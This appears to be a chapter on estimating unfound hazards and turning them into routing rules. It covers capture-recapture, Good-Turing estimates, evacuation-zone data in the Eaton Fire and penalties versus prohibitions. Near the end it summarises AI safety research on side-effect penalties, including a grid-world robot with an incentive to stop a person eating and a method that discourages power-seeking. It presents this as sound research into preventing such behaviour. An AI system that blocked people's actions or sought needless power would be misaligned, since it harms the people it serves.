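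## Estimating how many hazards remain unfound

A designer who has interviewed fire captains, searched a simulator and questioned language models will have a long list of hazards, but no method can prove that the list is complete. Many such lists are far from complete. *Safety Hazard Identification on Construction Projects* examined written plans for doing jobs safely on three British building projects. At most 6.7% of the plans named every hazard they should have, given what people already knew. Designers can, however, estimate how many hazards they have missed by using statistical methods that ecologists developed for counting animals and species.

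### Comparing two teams' lists

To estimate the number of deer in a forest, biologists catch some, mark them and let them go, then catch a second group. If half of the second group have marks, the first catch was probably about half of the population. This method, called *capture-recapture*, also works with two lists of hazards.

In an invented example, team A lists 24 hazards. Team B works separately and lists 20, of which 12 are also on A's list. B therefore found half of A's hazards. If it found half of all the others too, its 20 hazards are half of the total:

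estimated total = 24 × 20 / 12 = 40

The two lists contain 32 different hazards, so about 8 remain unfound.

This estimate is rough. A standard correction for small samples changes the total to 39.4, with a 95% margin of about 9 either way, so the number still unfound could be anything from 0 to 16. Thelin, Petersson and Runeson (2002), in *Confidence intervals for capture-recapture estimations in software inspections*, prefer such ranges to single figures because ranges give more information. If the lists have nothing in common, the basic formula gives no answer because it divides by zero.

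The formula also assumes that the teams work independently and that every hazard is equally easy to find. Teams with the same training tend to find the same hazards, which makes the estimate too low. Suppose there are really 80 hazards, 20 well known and 60 obscure. Each team has a 90% chance of finding any well-known hazard and a 10% chance of finding any obscure one. On average, the result is:

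| | Well known | Obscure | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hazards that exist | 20 | 60 | 80 |
| On each team's list | 18 | 6 | 24 |
| On both lists | 16.2 | 0.6 | 16.8 |

The formula gives 24 × 24 / 16.8, or about 34 hazards. The teams have found about 31, so they would conclude that 3 remain, when 49 actually do. A hazard that neither team could think of doesn't affect any number in the formula. Two language models with the same blind spots would produce the same false reassurance.

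Other mistakes make the estimate too high. If one team concentrates on software and the other on roads, their lists will overlap very little, even if together they have found nearly everything. Missing matches between the lists also raises the estimate. In the first example, a reviewer who recognized only 8 of the 12 matches would get a total of 60. Hazards that aren't real raise it too, because they lengthen one list without adding to the overlap. Takamatsu, Murakami and colleagues (2026), in *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization*, measured this effect in a computer-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis, using a complete index of which parts of the proof used which others. About 18% of the uses reported by a simple text search were false, and the resulting estimate was 1.22 times the true total. A designer should therefore remove implausible items from a language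 model's list before comparing it with another.

Caseley, Guerra and Froome (2006), in *Measuring Hazard Identification*, tried capture-recapture on a real project. Two contractors were competing to supply the British Ministry of Defence with equipment for a land vehicle, and each kept its own list of hazards. Independent safety auditors matched the lists halfway through the assessment and again at the end:

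| | Contractor 1 | Contractor 2 | On both lists | Different hazards found | Estimated total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Halfway | 45 | 33 | 22 | 56 | 67.5 |
| End | 40 | 41 | 35 | 46 | 46.9 |

The estimated number of unfound hazards fell from about 11 to 1. Caseley and colleagues think this may be because the contractors' work had matured. But the number of hazards the contractors had found also fell, from 56 to 46, so part of the change must come from how people worded, merged or matched the entries. One contractor had written "human error" where the other had three separate entries, including inadequate training. A different auditor did the second comparison, without seeing the results of the first.

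The comparison was useful even without the estimate. Each contractor listed a hazard that the other missed, excessive vibration in one case and inadequate ventilation in the other. At the end, the ministry told the winning contractor about some of the hazards it might have missed.

### How well the estimates have worked

Software engineers have tested capture-recapture more thoroughly, because they can use documents whose defects they already know. In *Quantitative Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models to Control Software Inspections*, Briand, El Emam and colleagues used data from NASA professionals who had searched requirements documents for defects. For every possible group of two or more inspectors, they compared the estimated number of defects with the actual number.

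The estimates were usually too low. No model was accurate enough with fewer than four inspectors, and the preferred model for three inspectors was typically off by more than 27%. With four or more, models that allowed for some defects being harder to find than others had a typical error of 5% to 16%, though a few estimates were far too high.

Briand and colleagues recommend a method called the jackknife. In its simplest form, it uses the number of hazards that only one person found:

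estimated total = hazards found + (*k* − 1) / *k* × hazards that only one person found

where *k* is the number of people. If four people find 32 hazards between them, and 12 of those are on only one person's list, the estimate is 32 + 9 = 41. The more hazards that only one person noticed, the more there probably are that nobody did.

An error of 5% to 16% is probably close to the best a designer can expect for a list of hazards. The inspectors searched for mistakes in documents of a fixed length, while a route planner's hazards can come from anywhere. There is also little evidence from everyday use. *Capture-recapture in software inspections after 10 years research* found that most evaluations recommended the jackknife but that the field still needed experience of applying it.

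Adding a fixed percentage to correct the low estimates may not be reliable. Wohlin, Runeson and Brantestam improved their estimates with a correction based on past experience in *An Experimental Evaluation of Capture-Recapture in Software Inspections*. But *A comprehensive evaluation of capture-recapture models for estimating software defect content* (2000) found theoretical limits to adjusting a model by its errors in earlier inspections, and confirmed them with data.

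A designer with only one team can test it on known hazards instead. The programmer Harlan Mills proposed adding fake defects to software and counting how many the testers caught. For a route planner, the designer could withhold ten accident reports from the team. If the team lists the hazards behind six of them, it finds about 60% of hazards. If it also lists 30 other hazards, there are probably about 50 of those in total. Critics of Mills's method argued that planted defects are much easier to find than real ones. The hazards behind reported accidents may also be easier to think of, so the team has probably found less than 60% of the others.

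### Counting the types seen only once

An operating system leaves a record of incidents, which a designer can use in another way. Suppose a company has recorded 200 incidents, and 14 of them are the only one of their type. *Good-Turing estimation*, which the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953, gives the chance that the next incident will be of a new type:

chance of a new type ≈ 14 / 200 = 7%

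This works because, if we shuffle the 200 incidents, the last one has a 14 in 200 chance of being the only one of its type. If it is, it would be new to someone who had seen only the other 199.

The estimate doesn't show how many types remain, because the 7% could come from one fairly common type or a thousand very rare ones. It can also be far off when there are few incidents. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) quotes a guarantee that, with probability at least 1 − γ,

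error ≤ 1/*N* + 2.42 × √(ln(4/γ) / *N*)

For 200 incidents and 95% confidence (γ = 0.05), the limit is about 36 percentage points, so the true chance could be as high as 43%. With 20,000 incidents, the limit falls to 3.6 points. The limit holds for every possible mix of types, so the error will usually be much smaller.

In *STADS*, Böhme (2018) applied the method to *fuzzing*, in which a program called a fuzzer tries to crash another program by feeding it huge numbers of semi-random inputs. In his example, the fuzzer tested software that reads images, and each path through the code counted as a type. After 12 hours and 63.6 million inputs, 447 paths had come up only once, so the chance that the next input would take a new path was about 7 in a million. After 24 hours and 124.8 million inputs, 95 paths had come up only once, and the chance had fallen to about 0.8 in a million.

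The time since the last new path, the usual measure of progress, would have suggested the opposite. It fell from 18 minutes at the first check to 31 seconds at the second because the fuzzer happened to have just found a new path.

The software never crashed. A crash would have counted as a new type, so the chance that the next input would cause one was also at most about 0.8 in a million. Böhme notes that such claims cover only inputs that the fuzzer can generate. Similarly, if a simulator doesn't model fire, its results can't limit the estimated risk from fire, however many simulated trips run without a new failure.

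Estimates of the total number of types seem less reliable. Böhme used a formula that adds *f*₁² / (2 × *f*₂) to the number already found, where *f*₁ is the number of types seen once and *f*₂ the number seen twice. The formula gave about 6,370 paths after 12 hours and about 5,200 after 24 hours. After a week, the fuzzer had found 5,392 paths, and the estimate was 5,408. The 12-hour estimate was therefore probably much too high, and the 24-hour estimate was certainly too low. This may be because the fuzzer bases new inputs on what it has already found, so its inputs aren't independent samples.

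### Tests without a failure

If tests have produced no failures, a designer can still estimate an upper limit on the failure rate. If each of *n* independent trials has a chance *p* of failure, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − *p*)^*n*, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*. After *n* such trials without a failure, the designer can therefore be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/*n*, a result known as the *rule of three*.

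After 500 test days without a failure, the limit is 3/500, or one day in 167. That doesn't rule out a fire that occurs on one day in 1,000. The chance that none of the test days has one is

0.999^500 ≈ 0.61

so the test would probably miss it. To have a 95% chance of meeting the fire at least once, the designer would need about 3,000 test days, or more than eight years.

Adding cars doesn't shorten the search much, because a thousand cars in one city on one dry day all drive in the same weather. Driving in many places helps more. The designer also has to recognize a failure when it happens. In the invented commute, for example, the planner's record of the fire day would show only a 33-minute saving.

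### Checking the results repeatedly

These calculations can mislead a developer who checks the results after every test and stops as soon as they look good. If each test has a 10% chance of revealing a new failure, a given run of 30 tests has only a 4% chance of revealing none. But a developer who keeps testing until 30 tests in a row reveal no new failure will eventually get that result, even if the chance of a new failure never changes.

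Li, Hays and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*, provide a limit that remains valid however often the developer checks. It works like a gambler who bets that the chance of a new failure is below some level *u*. After each test, the gambler's money is multiplied by

1 + λ × (*u* − *X*)

where *X* is 1 if the test reveals a new type of failure and 0 if it doesn't, and λ sets the size of the bet. With *u* = 0.1 and λ = 1, each test without a new failure adds 10% to the gambler's money, and each new failure takes away 90%. If the chance of a new failure really is 10% or more, the gambler can't expect to gain, and the probability of ever having 20 times the starting money is at most 1 in 20. So if the gambler does get that far, the developer can stop testing with 95% confidence that the chance is below 10%. This takes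 32 tests in a row without a new failure, close to the 30 that the rule of three requires.

Early tests usually reveal many failures, which would leave this gambler almost broke. Li and colleagues therefore spread the money over bets of many sizes that start at different times. They tried the method on records of coding agents, whose failures they had sorted into 538 types. The method needed an average of 3,045 sessions to establish that the chance of a new type of failure was below 10%. When an imperfect automatic judge did some of the labeling, people had to check only 896 sessions, but the method needed 8,943 in total.

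### What the numbers leave out

All these methods count hazards or incidents without weighting them by how much harm each could do. Suppose a designer has missed eight hazards. Seven would each do $10,000 of harm on average over the life of the system, and the eighth, an evacuated road, would do $5 million. A new team that finds the first seven has found 88% of the missed hazards, but those seven account for less than 2% of the harm from all eight.

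*Blind-Spot Mass* (Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh, 2026) proposes weighting each situation by how serious a mistake would be. In its example of a wearable sensor that recognizes what people are doing, a fall has five times the weight of ordinary walking. This helps with known situations for which there is little data, but nobody can give a weight to a hazard that nobody has named. People may also disagree about how serious a known hazard is. The two defense contractors agreed on the severity of only 23 of their 35 shared hazards, and for two of the other 12, one contractor's rating was "negligible" and the other's "catastrophic". Some of the differences had a good explanation, such as one design using more toxic materials.

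Another approach is to extrapolate from the worst results so far. *Risk Estimation in Differential Fuzzing via Extreme Value Theory* (2025) does this for differences in a program's resource use. Extrapolation makes sense when the worst case is a larger version of what testers have already seen, but a record of ten-minute delays is little help in predicting how many people would die in a fire.

The results also depend on what counts as one type. Pal and colleagues first sorted their sensor data into 14 activities. They then split the same data by the sensor's tilt and the intensity of movement, which produced 44 and then 78 types, and the share of situations with too little data rose each time. Similarly, if the company with 200 incidents split six floods recorded as one type into six types, it would have 20 types seen only once, and the estimated chance of a new type would rise from 7% to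 10%.

As with generated tests for software agents, it makes sense to count a failure as new only if existing safeguards wouldn't prevent it. Li and colleagues also suggest this definition.

Conditions can also change between testing and real use. Li and colleagues can correct for the difference only if the developer knows what it is. For example, if fires occur on one simulated day in 10 but one real day in 1,000, a new failure on a simulated fire day counts as a hundredth of a failure. A robotaxi company entering a new city may not know how often each hazard occurs there, in which case it can't calculate the correction.

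Finally, each estimate covers only what the same kind of search would eventually find. *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026) makes this point about estimates from repeated samples. If hardly any hazards appear in only one of 20 runs of a language model, the designer has found nearly all the hazards that model and prompt would produce, but a dispatcher might still quickly name a new one.

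### When to stop looking

Another round of searching is worthwhile if it costs less than the harm it can be expected to prevent:

expected new hazards × average harm that fixing each one prevents > cost of the round

Suppose 8 hazards remain, each new team costs $30,000 and finds half of the hazards that are left, and fixing a hazard prevents $20,000 of harm on average. The last column shows how the results change if each hazard also has a 1% chance of being a catastrophe that would do $50 million of harm.

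| Extra round | Expected new hazards | Harm prevented if all are ordinary | Harm prevented with a 1% chance of catastrophe |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First | 4 | $80,000 | $2.08 million |
| Second | 2 | $40,000 | $1.04 million |
| Third | 1 | $20,000 | $520,000 |

If all the hazards are ordinary, the designer should stop after two rounds. With the 1% chance of catastrophe, the designer should run seven. If that chance is only 0.01%, the designer should again stop after two. So the decision depends mostly on a probability that the designer has to guess, and much less on whether 8 or 12 hazards remain.

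Briand and colleagues point out that too high an estimate leads to an unnecessary inspection, while too low an estimate lets defects through. When a missed hazard could kill someone, the designer should therefore plan for the upper end of the range, which in the first example was 16 unfound hazards instead of 8.

The table's assumption that each new team finds half of the remaining hazards is optimistic. Teams with similar training will mostly find the easy hazards first, so later rounds may find almost nothing while the deadliest hazard remains. A designer who can run one more round should therefore recruit people who know different things, such as tow-truck drivers or the county's road crew, even if they find fewer hazards in total.

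The decision to stop should also depend on what the latest round found. If its new hazards are all minor, or existing safeguards cover them, stopping is reasonable. If even one could kill someone and no safeguard would prevent it, the designer should run another round, however small the estimated number of unfound hazards.

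## Turning a known hazard into data and a rule

After a designer has listed the hazards, the planner still needs a current value for each one and a rule for using it before the hazard can change a route. For example, if "evacuated road" is on the list and a driver sets out at 9:40 tonight, the planner needs data on which roads are under an evacuation order at 9:40. It also needs a rule for whether an order makes a road slower, closes it to everyone, or closes it only to people who have no need to be there.

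In 2017, nobody sent Waze the boundaries of the evacuation zone around the Skirball Fire. The app now has a feature for such zones.

### Waze's evacuation zones

Waze defines an evacuation zone as an area that an official organization is ordering people to leave. Its help page for partner agencies, as it stood in November 2025, describes a process that runs largely on email:

1. An agency draws the zone's boundary on a map and emails it to Waze from an official address, with one zone per file and the exact name that officials use for it.
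2. Waze adds the zone to its map. If volunteers supply a boundary, an official source has to verify it.
3. When the agency orders an evacuation, it emails the zone's name and the start and end times.
4. Waze activates the zone.

What happens next depends on when Waze received the boundary:

| | Boundary supplied in advance | Boundary sent during the emergency |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Driver's destination is in the zone | The app offers a chance to change it | The app offers a chance to change it |
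| Route passes through the zone | The app goes around by default, even if that takes longer | The app may still go through until the map has fully updated |

Waze's only explanation for the difference is that zones change quickly in a crisis. Another likely reason is that the app can issue a warning by checking whether the destination is inside the boundary, but must mark every stretch of road inside to plan a detour. The feature may therefore not protect a commuter passing through a new zone early in an emergency, when the danger may be growing fastest.

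Drivers can override the feature. Someone whose destination is in a zone sees a pop-up at the start of the trip and has to confirm or cancel the destination. Someone passing through can still pick the faster route from the list, unless Waze has marked its roads as closed. A designer copying this feature should also test what happens when a zone becomes active mid-trip, after the pop-up would have appeared.

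In November 2025, the pilot for zones supplied in advance covered only New York City, Florida, South Carolina, Georgia and Virginia Beach. All of these places face hurricanes, which usually give officials days of warning. The pilot did not include California, but officials can draw zones early for fires too. Los Angeles County had divided its communities into named zones well before the fires of January 2025. A county like this could send Waze all its boundaries beforehand and then only have to send the activation email during an emergency.

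Waze's *Building Resilient Communities* reports that during those fires the company shared 195 evacuation zones, which 17,100 drivers viewed, and closures on about 5,000 road segments, which affected 177,500 drives. It also sent the locations of 32 shelters to 2.5 million drivers. This was much more information than Waze passed on in 2017, though the 2025 fires were also far larger. A driver can view a zone on the map and still follow a route through it, so these figures don't show how many drivers the app kept away from a fire or sent toward one.

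### When the order comes late

Even a perfect link between officials and the app can deliver an order only after someone has issued it. The Eaton Fire began at about 6:15 p.m. on January 7, 2025, in the mountains above Altadena, a community north of Pasadena. Lake Avenue runs north to south through Altadena, and the zones on either side of it received their orders many hours apart. Los Angeles County's *Investigation Report of the Eaton Fire Evacuation Alerts*, which the consulting firm Citygate Associates wrote in 2026, gives these times:

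| Time | Event |
| --- | --- |
| 7:26 p.m. | The county issues its first evacuation orders, including some for zones east of Lake Avenue |
| 9:00 p.m. | It orders people out of the zones immediately east of the avenue |
| 11:49 p.m. | A fire chief reports a building on fire west of the avenue |
| 2:18 a.m. | Commanders hear that the fire is moving west and begin choosing more zones |
| About 3:00 a.m. | Their choice reaches the emergency operations center |
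| 3:25 a.m. | The county issues orders for zones west of the avenue |
| 5:13 a.m. | The main fire front is one block west of the avenue |

The earlier hazard analysis of a navigation app produced the constraint that evacuation boundaries must reach the planner within five minutes of the order. In the Eaton Fire, a planner could have met that constraint and still received the western orders at 3:30 a.m., more than three and a half hours after the first report of a burning building there. By January 21, investigators had confirmed 17 deaths in the fire. All occurred in parts of western Altadena that received orders many hours after the fire started, according to FireRescue1's *Report criticizes L.A. County wildfire response*.

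The reviews give conflicting explanations for the timing of the orders. McChrystal Group's *After Action Review of Alerts and Evacuations* (2025), which the county commissioned, found a series of weaknesses and no single point of failure. The weaknesses included an emergency management office with only 37 full-time employees and contradictory policies about who could decide on an evacuation. According to PBS SoCal's *After action report finds outdated unclear and contradictory alerts*, the review also reported that just before midnight, firefighters in the field had suggested evacuating the area west of Lake Avenue.

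Citygate disputes this. It found text messages from that time about two zones in Sierra Madre, on the other side of the fire, but could not confirm that anyone had made a suggestion about western Altadena. It concluded that commanders had not failed, because they couldn't see the fire in the canyons and wind had grounded every aircraft by 6:45 p.m. McChrystal Group (2026) then added the messages to its account, but kept the recollection of a suggestion before midnight and did not change its findings.

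State investigators have since sided more with the critics. A report for the governor affirmed failures by city and county agencies to plan, communicate and respond (MyNewsLA, *State Investigation Affirms Failures of LA City, County Response*, 2026). In December 2026 the state auditor also cited delayed evacuation alerts (MyNewsLA, *Audit Finds Delayed Alerts in Palisades, Eaton Fires*, 2026).

The disagreement matters to a county because clarifying authority and getting better views of a fire require different changes. A route planner needs the same protection either way, since it can't treat the lack of an order as evidence that a road is safe. Suppose 10 of the 100 roads near a large fire are dangerous, and officials have so far issued orders for 6 of those and none of the safe ones. Of the 94 roads without an order, 4 are dangerous, or about 1 in 24. On an ordinary day the share might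 be 1 in 100,000, but a planner that stores only "order" or "no order" treats a road without an order the same way on both days.

The database therefore needs at least three values for a road: under an order, confirmed clear, and unknown. Near a fire, a road should count as clear only if there is recent evidence, such as a patrol report. Elsewhere, a road marked "unknown" can be used as normal.

A designer could also have the planner treat every zone next to one under an order as if it had a warning. The county had no such policy for its own alerts in January 2025, though it sometimes issued warnings this way. This rule would have flagged the zones just across Lake Avenue at 9:00 p.m., more than six hours before their own orders. It would also cause detours around many neighborhoods that never burn, but that seems a small inconvenience for people who are only passing through.

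Weather data can also fill some of the gap. *Multilingual Agent System for Inclusive Wildfire Evacuation Guidance* (Kulkarni, Tong and colleagues, 2026) describes BEACON, an experimental evacuation app that calculates an hourly fire-danger score from wind gusts, dry air, soil moisture and snow. The app discards a route if too much of it runs through high-scoring areas, so it can avoid a dry, windy canyon even if nobody has reported a fire there.

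### Roads that are open, and reports that won't go away

Once officials decide to close a road, better software can tell drivers sooner. In July 2026 the mapping company Esri began letting agencies pass road closures from its software to Google Maps and Waze. More than 100 communities were already contributing closures, according to Mitchell in *Esri Opens Community Maps Road Closure Sharing to Google Maps And Waze*. Sharing closures this way should shorten the chain of checks that slowed closure reports in Los Angeles in 2017. It could also send a mistake to both apps at once, so an agency needs an equally quick way to withdraw a closure.

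False closures can also do harm. In September 2026 Google Maps showed the A9, a trunk road in Scotland, as closed when it was open. The app sent drivers onto a single-lane road through several Perthshire villages, and two-way traffic soon overwhelmed it. *Google Maps Glitch Wreaks Havoc In Scotland* (deCourville, 2026) reports that some drivers had to reverse to get out and others sped past people's homes. Google said it had fixed the problem, but users still reported trouble days later. Residents of three villages couldn't leave home, according to *À cause d'un bug, Google Maps envoie de nombreux automobilistes* (Loupia, 2026).

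If an ambulance had needed to reach one of those villages, a false safety report could have led to a death. A planner should therefore check whether a detour can carry the diverted traffic. It could also compare the reported closure with its own data, because hundreds of phones moving at 60 mph along a "closed" trunk road are strong evidence that the road is open.

Official notices are sometimes hard to interpret. In September 2025, Google Maps showed Reykjanesbraut, the main road to Iceland's international airport, as closed near a construction site and rerouted many travelers. The road was open, with a lower speed limit. Iceland Monitor's *Google Maps error says Reykjanesbraut is closed* (2025) does not establish whether Google made the error or the road agency's signs were unclear. This kind of mistake is more likely when a data field can hold only "open" or "closed".

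Reports can also outlive the hazard. On Google Maps, a user's report of a crash or an object on the road normally expires if no other driver confirms it. *Google Maps is flooded with incident reports that won't go away* (McNeal, 2026) describes how users in October 2026 found reports that had stayed on the map for hours or days, including around Chicago, Indianapolis and Minneapolis. Drivers who keep seeing reports of crashes that aren't there will probably start to ignore accurate ones.

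But automatic expiry would be a dangerous rule for some hazards. It works for a stalled truck, because plenty of drivers pass the spot and can confirm that the truck is still there. Nobody drives across a collapsed bridge to confirm that it is still missing. If a report of the Hickory bridge had expired for lack of confirmation, the silence would have meant only that people were staying away. A designer should set the rule separately for each hazard:

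| Hazard | If nobody confirms the report |
| --- | --- |
| Stalled truck | Remove it after an hour or so |
| Flooded road | Keep it until the water has had time to drain and a recent report shows the road is clear |
| Evacuation order | Keep it until the agency lifts it |
| Collapsed bridge | Keep it until an inspector or the road's owner confirms the repair |

When an evacuation order has a fixed end time, like those in Waze's activation emails, the zone could turn off while it is still burning if the official who should extend the order is busy with the fire. It would be safer for the app to request confirmation from the agency as the end time approaches, and to keep the zone active until the agency replies.

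### A penalty or a prohibition

Suppose the planner has correct, current data about the fire, and the designer adds a 30-minute penalty for a burning road. On the day of the fire, the back road in the invented commute scores 52 minutes, which is still better than the main road's 55.

A slightly larger penalty would fix that day but not a worse one, because the jam on the main road grows with the number of people who flee:

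| Main road | Back road plus 30-minute penalty | Planner's choice |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 45 min | 52 min | Main road |
| 55 min | 52 min | Back road, into the fire |
| 90 min | 52 min | Back road, into the fire |

The penalty would work in a designer's test on a small evacuation, but it fails in large ones, when the fire is likely to be most dangerous. It has to exceed the largest time saving a fire could produce, which nobody knows in advance.

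A prohibition avoids the problem by removing burning roads from the map before the planner compares times. BEACON does this by combining active fire perimeters, evacuation areas, places with a high danger score and reported hazards into one forbidden region, then using routing software to find a path to a shelter that stays outside it. Kulkarni and colleagues tried it on Colorado fires from the summer of 2025, and near one active fire in Montrose County its routes consistently avoided every burning area. Commercial routing services returned paths through areas the researchers had asked them to exclude. These were informal observations, without a count of routes or any measure of how often drivers would have been safer.

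A ban on every road in an evacuation zone would forbid the trip that residents have been ordered to make, because they have to cross part of the zone to get out. Kulkarni and colleagues don't explain how their rule treats someone who starts inside the zone. If BEACON finds no safe route to any shelter, it sends a notification and tells the user to call 911.

That is a sensible last resort for one stranded family, but it may not work for a whole town. Between about 1 and 2 a.m. on the night of the Eaton Fire, crews were handling roughly 30 separate burning buildings, and commanders had few crews left to send. An app that can't offer a safe route should still show the least dangerous one it knows, clearly marked as dangerous, along with any official advice about sheltering in place.

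One way to do this is to keep the penalty but make it very large. Suppose every road out of a canyon crosses the fire. One route takes 6 minutes with four burning segments, and another takes 15 minutes with one. A prohibition on burning segments would reject both. With a penalty of 10,000 minutes per burning segment, the first scores 40,006 and the second 10,015, so the planner picks the second. If there were a route that avoided the fire, it would score thousands of minutes lower, and the planner would pick it, as it would under a prohibition.

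The size of the penalty then serves only to rank the dangers, so fire and evacuation need different numbers. If both carried a penalty of 10,000, the planner would send a family through one burning segment to avoid two that are under an evacuation order. With 10,000 for an evacuated segment and 10 million for a burning one, it would choose the evacuated streets. The planner also has to warn the driver when the best route's score is in the thousands, because a dangerous route looks the same on the map as a safe one. A robotaxi that hasn't yet picked anyone up should cancel the trip if the score is that high.

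*CARRS* (Sello, Adeliyi and Hanslo, 2026) combines the two kinds of rule in a router for ambulances, fire engines and police cars. The router excludes roads that break a hard physical limit and penalizes roads that break an operational rule. If strict rules block every route, it relaxes them in steps. In simulations on South African road networks, its routes met between 90% and 100% of the constraints for each type of vehicle. The small deviations included sending fire engines through tunnels that the strict rules barred to them.

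Whether that is acceptable depends on whether the tunnel was off limits for legal or physical reasons, so the designer has to record the reason for each constraint.

### Who may enter the zone

An evacuation order keeps most people out of a zone but creates urgent reasons for others to go in. On the first evening of the Eaton Fire, responders had to move about 250 patients from a convalescent hospital in Pasadena. Later that night they spent hours evacuating a retirement community in Altadena, where many residents had to be carried down flights of stairs. A route planner that blocked every route into the zone would have been useless to an ambulance or bus driver on the way to help.

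Waze lets every driver override the default, which is simple and covers people whom an official list of responders might omit, such as a neighbor with a van. But it also gives a commuter who is late for work the same option as a paramedic. An alternative is to give agencies their own accounts, but someone has to keep those accounts up to date, and crews who come from other counties to help may not have one.

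The rule can instead depend on what the driver is trying to do:

| Driver | What the planner does |
| --- | --- |
| Passing through the zone | Goes around, whatever the delay |
| Heading into it | Warns the driver, offers shelters and asks for a reason to continue |
| Leaving it | Finds a way out, allowing evacuated roads but avoiding reported fire |
| Responding to the emergency | Allows entry and shows where the fire is |

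Waze doesn't offer routes along roads it has marked as closed. This keeps a fire engine off a washed-out road, but could also keep it off a road that the police have closed to everyone else. Agencies should therefore send the reason for a closure along with its location, so that routing apps can allow exceptions for a police cordon but not for a washed-out road or a missing bridge.

### Protection against hazards nobody has found

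All these rules apply only to hazards that someone has already identified. For the rest, a designer can set general limits on what the system does.

The most direct way to turn a known hazard into a rule is to narrow the operating limits. After the flood in San Antonio, Waymo kept its cars away from fast roads where flooding was likely. Such a limit can also protect against other hazards, because bad conditions tend to bring several dangers at once. The National Weather Service issued a Red Flag Warning, its alert for extreme fire weather, two days before the Eaton Fire. A planner that kept to main roads during such warnings would have avoided many foothill streets on January 7 before the fire started. It would also have avoided some of the trees and power lines that the wind brought down, even though it had no variable for either.

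The limit has little downside if such warnings are rare, but it doesn't help with a hazard that occurs on a calm day. It can also make things worse if the main road closes, so the planner should be able to drop the limit for people who are trying to leave.

A system can also stop and ask a person when something looks unusual, as the cautious robots that avoided unfamiliar lava might do if someone were available. A route planner could ask about an unusually empty road, and it should ask a county dispatcher, because a driver from out of town probably can't explain why the road is empty. The designer also has to decide what happens if nobody replies. A navigation app can fall back on the main road, but a robotaxi that waits for an answer in the last open lane of a flooded street blocks everyone behind it.

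Asking doesn't help with a hazard that changes nothing the system measures, such as a bridge that has become too weak for trucks.

Penalties on side effects take a different approach. Instead of describing every kind of damage, the designer discourages the system from closing off possibilities. In *Penalizing Side Effects Using Stepwise Relative Reachability* (2018), Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues measure this with

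penalty = (1 / *N*) × sum of max(*R*(baseline, *s*) − *R*(now, *s*), 0) over all *N* situations *s*

Here *R*(*x*, *s*) measures how easily the system could get from situation *x* to situation *s*, on a scale from 0 (impossible) to 1 (immediate). The baseline is the situation that would exist if the system had done nothing. The designer multiplies the penalty by a chosen weight and subtracts the result from the task reward.

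Suppose a robot can bring about ten situations, five of them with an intact vase. For simplicity, each situation counts as 1 if the robot can reach it and 0 if it can't. If the robot breaks the vase, it can never reach those five again, so the penalty is 5/10 = 0.5. If it moves a chair that it can later move back, it can still reach all ten, so the penalty is zero.

Krakovna and colleagues tested the penalty in small grid worlds. In one, the shortest path to the goal pushed a box into a corner, where the robot could never retrieve it. With the penalty, the robot took a longer path that kept the box movable. In another, a dish of sushi moved along a conveyor belt toward a hungry person. A robot that compared the world with its starting state had an incentive to stop the person from eating, since eating the sushi can't be undone. Comparing the world with what would have happened anyway removed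 that incentive.

*Attainable utility preservation*, which Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli introduced in *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation* (2020), uses goals instead of situations. It penalizes an action for changing how well the system could pursue a set of other goals, compared with doing nothing. It penalizes increases as well as decreases, which discourages the system from gaining power it doesn't need. The method worked in grid worlds even with randomly chosen goals. In *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (2020), Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli tested it in larger worlds based on Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die by simple rules. A single random goal was enough for the system to avoid many side effects while still finishing its task.

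These results are encouraging because nobody had to list the things worth protecting. But the designer still has to choose the penalty's weight, and too strong a penalty makes the system do nothing. The penalty can also stop a system from preventing harm or from keeping something useful running, such as the toy train in the test by Shah and colleagues.

Such a penalty would have almost no effect in the case of the burning canyon, because a planner with no variable for fire would calculate that the car can always drive back out.

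A side-effect penalty might have been more useful in the Perthshire villages, where the harm fell on people who weren't using the app. But the standard versions measure what the system can still do, not what the villagers can still do. Each route also does almost no damage by itself, since one more car on a single-lane road hardly delays anyone. To catch the problem, a designer would have to add up the effect of all the cars the app redirects and count the homes from which people could still reach the main road within, say, 15 minutes.
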